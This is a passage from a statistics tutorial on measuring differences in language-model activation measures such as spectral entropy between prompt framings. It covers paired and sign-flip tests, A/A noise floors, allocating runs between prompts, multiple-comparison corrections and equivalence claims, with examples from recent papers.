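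A random rotation of the activations, another control on the paper's list, cannot work for spectral entropy. Applying the same rotation Q to every activation turns the covariance matrix Σ into QΣQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Every rotated copy would have the same spectral entropy as the original, so p would always be 1, however strong the effect. Rotation suits measures that depend on particular coordinates, such as the size of the largest coordinate.

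If the gap is larger in the trained model than in nearly all the untrained ones, training contributes to it. That would not show that the model is responding to emotion, because it has also learned about topics and styles that may differ between the two sets of prompts.

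## Judging a difference between two conditions

The constructed study used different texts for its emotional and neutral prompts, and most of the uncertainty came from differences between prompts. The researcher can remove most of that uncertainty by using the same prompts in both conditions.

### The same 20 prompts under two framings

She gives each of 20 requests a plain framing and an emotional one, which adds an opening sentence about how upset the user is. She samples five answers per framing, cuts them all to 200 tokens and re-encodes them in the same configuration. Spectral entropy is again 0.10 nats higher on average under the emotional framing.

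A paired test uses one number per prompt: its average entropy under the emotional framing minus its average under the plain one. The subtraction removes the prompt's general level, leaving the effect of the framing on that prompt and the noise in the two averages. Suppose the effect varies between prompts with a variance D of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.10 nats. With W = 0.0225 and k = 5 runs, each difference has a variance of

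D + 2W/k = 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019

The standard error of the average difference is √(0.019/20) = 0.031. The difference is therefore 3.2 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.004), with a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.16 nats.

For a single prompt, the standard error of the difference is √0.009 = 0.095 nats, so a gap of 0.10 is about one standard error and well below the minimal detectable change of 0.19 nats for five-run averages. The average effect can still be real, because the noise largely cancels across 20 separate prompts. With these variances, the measure would rise by more than 0.19 nats on about five of the 20 prompts and fall by any amount on about five.

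| Claim | Standard error (nats) | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framing raises entropy on average for prompts of this kind | 0.031 | 3.2 |
| The framing raises entropy on average for these 20 prompts | 0.021 | 4.7 |
| The framing raises entropy for one particular prompt | 0.095 | 1.1 |

The data do not support the claim that the framing raises entropy for every prompt. If the true effects are normally distributed with an average of 0.10 nats and a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, the framing lowers entropy for about 16 per cent of prompts. She would need about 35 runs per framing to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.10-nat rise in entropy for one chosen prompt.

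All three claims also apply to only one wording of the emotional framing. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models for medical, salary and legal advice and signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit statement. The changes in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. The researcher should therefore test several wordings before making a claim about emotional framing in general.

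### The A/A comparison

The standard error of 0.031 depends on a formula and its assumptions. An A/A comparison checks the whole analysis on data that contain no effect. For this, the researcher needs ten answers per prompt, all under the plain framing:

1. She randomly divides each prompt's ten runs into two groups of five and labels one group "emotional".
2. She passes both groups through exactly the analysis she used for the real comparison.
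3. She records the difference and its p-value.
4. She repeats this with 1,000 new random splits.

The differences should average zero, with a standard deviation of √(0.009/20) = 0.021 nats, so about 95 per cent will lie within 0.042 of zero. This spread is the empirical noise floor. About 5 per cent of the p-values should be below 0.05. If many more are, the test is faulty.

A researcher with only five plain runs per prompt can split them into groups of two and three. Smaller groups are noisier, so the noise floor from this split is about 1.4 times as wide as the floor for groups of five, and she should divide it by that factor.

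The A/A floor is lower than the standard error of the real comparison because the A/A splits don't include variation in the framing's effect across prompts. A gap of 0.05 nats would exceed the floor, which is good evidence that the framing has an effect on these 20 prompts. But the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it is weaker evidence of an effect on prompts in general.

The split also has to match the study's design. If the real conditions use different prompts, splitting the runs of each prompt will not reveal pseudo-replication, because both groups will contain the same prompts. She should randomly assign whole prompts to the two groups instead. A test that treats all the runs as independent would then report a significant difference in about a third of the splits, as it did with five runs per prompt and an ICC of 0.80.

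Running the splits through the full analysis matters most when the analysis involves a choice. Suppose she computes the gap at 32 layers and reports the largest. If the layers were independent, the largest A/A difference would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations from zero, or 0.049 nats, and it would exceed 0.067 in one split in 20. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figures would be lower, but repeating the choice of layer in every split accounts for that similarity automatically.

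*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies this logic to directions in activation space estimated from training examples. One control shuffles the examples' labels and repeats the estimation, so any effect of the resulting direction must come from the procedure. Another uses a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the activations. The paper treats shuffling as the stricter test because the shuffled labels go through the same fitting as the real ones.

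*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) repeatedly splits ten trained copies of a model into two groups of five, as in the A/A comparison above. To measure reliability, it correlates the two groups' average results and applies the Spearman-Brown correction.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and had started interpreting differences between datasets and training recipes before they measured run-to-run noise. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured.

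They estimate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per recipe. The estimate is rough because it uses a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs. The 95 per cent interval for that standard deviation is about 2.3 to 28 points, so the number of runs needed per recipe could be anywhere from 3 to 400.

### Flipping the signs

Unlike the t-test, a sign-flip permutation test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the framing has no effect on any prompt, the labels "plain" and "emotional" are arbitrary, so each prompt's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher randomly flips or keeps the sign of each difference, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the real one, counting the real one among them.

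Suppose five prompts have differences of 0.21, 0.16, 0.12, 0.05 and −0.04, which average 0.10. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs. Four give an average of at least 0.10 in either direction: the original, the one with every difference positive, and these two with all their signs reversed. The p-value is therefore 4/32 = 0.125.

With five prompts, the sign-flip test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/32 ≈ 0.06, however large the effect. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of models that process brain signals, uses the test with a bootstrap interval and notes the limited resolution of its p-values at small sample sizes. Twenty prompts give over a million sign patterns, so resolution is no longer a problem, and a random sample of 10,000 patterns is enough for a single test.

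The researcher must flip the sign of a prompt's difference for all its runs together. Flipping each run separately would be pseudo-replication. If the framing has opposite effects on different prompts, the test of the average is only approximate, although it works well when the effects are roughly symmetrical around their average.

### What belongs in the noise floor

The noise floor must include every source of noise that differs between the conditions. An A/A comparison within one session covers only sampling noise. If the researcher runs the plain framing on one server and the emotional framing on another, the A/A comparison must also compare runs from different servers.

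*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) scores systems by how many of 120 tasks they solve. The standard deviation was 0.19 tasks across four repetitions from the same frozen starting material, but 2.24 tasks across new random draws of the starting material. An error bar based only on the frozen draw would have been about a twelfth of the right size. The paper compares systems on identical draws so that variation between draws cancels.

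It also measured an offset that shifted every result within a run by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1.63 tasks between runs. Averaging three repetitions within a run does not reduce it. In the constructed study, a session offset with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats would raise the standard error of the gap from 0.031 to √(0.031² + 2 × 0.03²) = 0.052 if each framing had its own session. The gap of 0.10 nats would no longer be significant. Running both framings of every prompt in the same session, in random order, removes the offset.

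Repeating only the last step of an analysis can also give a noise floor that is too low. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, generated one greedy answer to each of 200 test prompts and had another model judge whether it was unsafe. In one evaluation, a model trained with a method called GRPO had an unsafe rate 3.0 points above the original model's, but when they repeated the evaluation, it was 5.5 points below. When the judge graded the saved answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time in 98.7 per cent of cases. Nearly all the instability therefore came from generating new text, which re-judging saved answers does not measure.

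An ordinary A/A comparison measures only noise, so it misses the systematic difference in answer length between the conditions. If the researcher had not cut her answers to 200 tokens, she could check the influence of length by comparing two groups of plain answers, with one group cut to the lengths of the emotional answers. The differences would then centre on the size of the length effect instead of zero.

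Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, use a placebo control for an activation measure. They placed different prefixes before the same prompts, including "You are a Math Expert." and a tag naming the subject. They measured Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all coordinates of an activation are the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. In early and middle layers, the prefixes usually lowered sparsity by 0.005 to 0.015. A placebo tag with the same format but random contents barely changed it, so length or format is unlikely to explain the drop.

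Rounding cannot explain the reduction either. Random noise of 1 per cent of the vector's length, as in Khatri's bfloat16 measurements, would change the Hoyer sparsity of one 4,096-coordinate activation by roughly 0.0002. The placebo is the more useful control because it shows how much an irrelevant change of prefix affects the measure. The experiment also uses the same random seeds for every prefix, but this does not match the sampling noise in generated answers, because the same random numbers can select different words once two prefixes give different token probabilities.

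### Spending 100 runs per condition

The variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of runs between prompts and repeats. With n prompts and k runs of each prompt per framing, the standard error of the average paired difference is √[(D + 2W/k)/n].

| Prompts | Runs per prompt and framing | Standard error (nats) | A gap of 0.10 in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 0.049 | 2.0 |
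| 10 | 10 | 0.038 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.031 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.025 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.023 | 4.3 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.022 | 4.5 |

As in the unpaired comparison, one run each of 100 prompts is the most precise design. Running 20 prompts more times reduces only the sampling noise, so the standard error can't go below √(0.01/20) = 0.022. Even with 20 runs per prompt, or 400 per condition, it would be 0.025, slightly higher than with 100 prompts run once.

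Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models on benchmarks. When both models answered the same questions, the noise from sampled answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that two models with about 50 per cent accuracy must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing. Pairing their scores by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

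The advice differs because a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so repeated answers are the only way to gain precision. The constructed study has the same pattern of noise. With one run per framing, sampling contributes 0.045 to the variance of each difference, and variation in the effect across prompts contributes 0.01. If the researcher could not write more prompts, more runs would improve her precision, up to the limit in the last row of the table.

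In practice, writing a good prompt takes longer than running it. If writing a new prompt takes as long as c pairs of runs, the best number of runs per framing is about √(c × 2W/D), or √(4.5c) here. That is about two runs when c = 1 and about seven when c = 10.

With only one run per prompt, the researcher also could not tell whether a large spread in the differences came from sampling noise or from the framing affecting prompts differently. Repeating a random 20 of the 100 prompts would be enough for a rough answer.

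*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these components for agents in a simulated grid world. It estimates how much variance comes from training seeds, from maps, from the interaction of the two (some seeds do better on particular maps) and from repeated evaluation of the same agent on the same map. It then uses these estimates to calculate the variance of an average score for any number of seeds, maps and evaluations. A researcher could do the same for an activation measure by estimating D and W in a pilot before choosing a design.

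### Signal-to-noise ratios in recent papers

Some papers use a single ratio to compare the difference between conditions with run-to-run variation. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) asked language models for research hypotheses about batteries, with or without a list of relevant facts in the prompt. They scored each answer by the share of the supplied facts whose key terms appeared in it. To check that the conditions differed by more than generation noise, they divided the range of the condition averages by the standard deviation between repeated answers. They report ratios of 18.1 for Llama-3.1-70B and 14.7 for Mistral-7B.

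One of the five conditions supplied no facts, so its score is zero by convention. Including it makes the range very large. It also lowers the average standard deviation, because a score that is always zero has no noise. Removing this condition changes the ratios greatly.

| Model | Conditions | Range of averages | Average standard deviation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | All five | 0.910 | 0.050 | 18.1 |
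| Llama-3.1-70B | Four that supplied facts | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | All five | 0.917 | 0.062 | 14.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Four that supplied facts | 0.102 | 0.078 | 1.3 |

Ratios near 1 show only that the original ratios are almost uninformative about the conditions of interest. The remaining conditions may still differ, and an average over many problems can reveal differences much smaller than the noise in one answer. The paired sign-flip tests elsewhere in the paper are more informative. Replacing the relevant facts with facts from another problem lowered the score by 0.038 for Llama (p = 0.07) and 0.008 for Mistral (p = 1.0). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has no signal-to-noise ratio in the paper, the difference was 0.290 (p < 0.0001). Sourav and colleagues also recognise that the zero is artificial and add a second score that compares every answer with the same full list of facts.

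Tonneau and colleagues report that run-to-run variation in GPT-5.2's answers was 5 to 18 times smaller than the spread between cues. For each task and cue, they ran 150 prompts five times each. In the legal task, the average share of "yes" answers ranged from 0.270 to 0.383 across eight conditions, and no condition's average had a standard deviation above 0.021 across the five runs.

This standard deviation comes from rerunning fixed prompts, so it doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts. If each condition had its own random set of 150 legal questions, the standard error of a share near 0.33 would be about 0.038. The largest and smallest of eight such shares would differ by about 0.11 even if the cues had no effect, which matches the observed range. Using the same questions under every cue would remove most of this variation, and the paper's main analysis uses far more prompts.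 But the ratio alone isn't enough to tell an effect of the cue from a difference between the questions.

A range also grows with the number of conditions. With no real differences, two averages are typically about 1.1 standard errors apart, while the range of eight is typically about 2.8. The ratio covers differences between cues, but a study of bias also needs a noise floor for differences between groups. For OLMo2-7B, the average ratio of Black users' outcomes to White users' was 1.012, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across seeds. This is within one standard deviation of no difference, though opposite effects of different cues could cancel out in the average.

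In their analysis of whole sessions, Salvi and Wolfson used another ratio, the average distance between conditions divided by the average distance within a condition. For spectral entropy it was 1.057, where 1 means complete overlap. A reader cannot interpret this ratio without knowing how far it varies from 1 by chance. An average difference with an interval would be much clearer.

### Many layers and many metrics

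If the researcher computes six measures at each of 32 layers, about 10 of the 192 tests will be significant at the 5 per cent level even if the framing has no effect. These false positives tend to appear together because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Eight significant layers in a row may therefore result from a single chance fluctuation.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/192 = 0.00026. With 20 prompts and five runs, a gap would have to be about 0.14 nats to pass, so the 0.10-nat gap would fail. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positives and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/192, the next with 0.05/191 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Dadfar used, a p-value of 0.004 would pass if at least 16 other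 tests had p-values as small.

Bonferroni and Holm don't account for the similarity between layers, so they are often stricter than necessary. A permutation test can account for this similarity. For each random pattern of sign flips, the researcher applies the same flips to all 192 measures, computes their t statistics and records the largest. An observed result is significant if its t exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima. If the 192 tests behaved like ten independent ones, an unadjusted p-value of 0.004 would be significant.

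*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses the largest difference across all features as its test statistic. The largest difference in average activation between two groups of inputs was 31.55. In 200 random relabellings, the largest difference averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55. The paper used raw differences because dividing by each feature's standard deviation made the statistic larger under random labels than under real ones. Raw differences are reasonable for features, which share a scale, but comparing measures on different scales, such as spectral entropy and activation norms, requires a standardised statistic.

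Stricter thresholds also need more permutations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of deleting a direction from the activations with the effects of deleting 500 random ones. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/501, or about 0.002, which is low enough for its eight main tests with Holm's method. Reaching a p-value of 0.00026 would take nearly 4,000 random directions.

Researchers sometimes estimate noise from the many effects they measure, assuming that most are zero. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tried this with 16 combinations of design choices for small language models, and estimated the noise in each effect on the training loss at 0.0102 nats. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, which implies noise of about 0.0018 nats for an effect measured with one seed. The assumption probably failed because many of the choices did matter, and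 relying on the larger noise estimate would have hidden real effects. With two seeds and a correction for 15 comparisons, the paper's margin was ±0.0043 nats.

Correction does not help if the null hypothesis is too easy to reject. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about how models trained on biological data arrange genes in their activations. Many results that looked convincing against randomly shuffled data disappeared when the shuffling preserved the strongest known confound, which is that genes that are active together tend to lie close together. The equivalent for spectral entropy would be to compare texts only with others of similar length and vocabulary.

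Confirming a result on held-out prompts is simpler than any correction. The researcher explores all 192 combinations on one set of prompts, chooses one measure at one layer, and tests only that on new prompts at the ordinary 5 per cent level. With 50 new prompts run once per framing, she would detect a true gap of 0.10 nats more than four times out of five. The gap on the new prompts will usually be smaller than in the exploratory data, since she chose the combination for its large gap. Rerunning the old prompts would not be enough, because anything peculiar to them would appear again.

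### Claiming that nothing changed

A difference that is not significant may be zero, or the study may be too small to detect it. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran each statement in its dataset five times, and none of its differences reached two standard errors. The paper still treats the results as establishing the sign and approximate size of the effects. That claim is too strong because, without other information, when an estimated effect is one standard error from zero, there is roughly a one in six chance that the true effect has the opposite sign.

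*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in images, measured its noise floor before making comparisons, which is good practice. Three repeats of each combination of model and condition gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points and a threshold of 1.93 points for a difference between two single runs. The paper calls smaller differences "flat", but a true difference of 1.9 points would fall below this threshold about half the time. The noise also varied thirteenfold between combinations, so a single threshold is too low for the noisiest and too high for the quietest.

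To claim that two conditions are equivalent, a researcher has to state a margin, the largest difference she would consider unimportant, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one of whether the difference is above the lower limit of the margin and one of whether it is below the upper limit, each at the 5 per cent level. Both tests pass when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin.

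Suppose a polite framing changes spectral entropy by 0.02 nats, with a standard error of 0.031. The 90 per cent confidence interval is −0.03 to 0.07. If the equivalence margin is ±0.05 nats, the researcher can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. For an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, she would need about 190 prompts, each run once per framing.

She should choose the margin before seeing the data and base it on what the measure means. In the 25-direction example, using 200 tokens of text instead of 100 shifted spectral entropy by about 0.06 nats. She might decide that a framing effect smaller than this would not interest anyone.

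After their greedy evaluations proved unstable, Latif and colleagues generated eight answers to each of the 200 prompts and resampled whole prompts to get intervals. The GRPO-trained model's unsafe rate was 0.19 points below the original's, with a 95 per cent interval of −1.9 to +1.6 for the difference. They warn against reading this as evidence that the model's behaviour had not changed, because the unsafe rate rose by an estimated 0.9 points on one benchmark and fell by an estimated 1.3 on the other. They could have claimed that the average rates were equivalent if they had fixed a margin of two points in advance, but not if they had fixed a margin of one.

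### What a paper should report

A paper that compares an activation measure between conditions should give:

- the number of prompts and of runs per prompt, and which of these the tests treat as independent
- the exact formula, layer and tokens, with the length of the texts in each condition
- the batch size, number format, hardware and software for each condition, and whether the conditions ran together
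- the average difference in the measure's own units, with an interval
- the variance between runs of one prompt and the variance of the effect between prompts
- the results of an A/A comparison, with the sources of noise it included
- every layer, measure and setting tried, the correction used, and any test on new prompts
- the margin behind any claim of no difference, and when the researchers chose it
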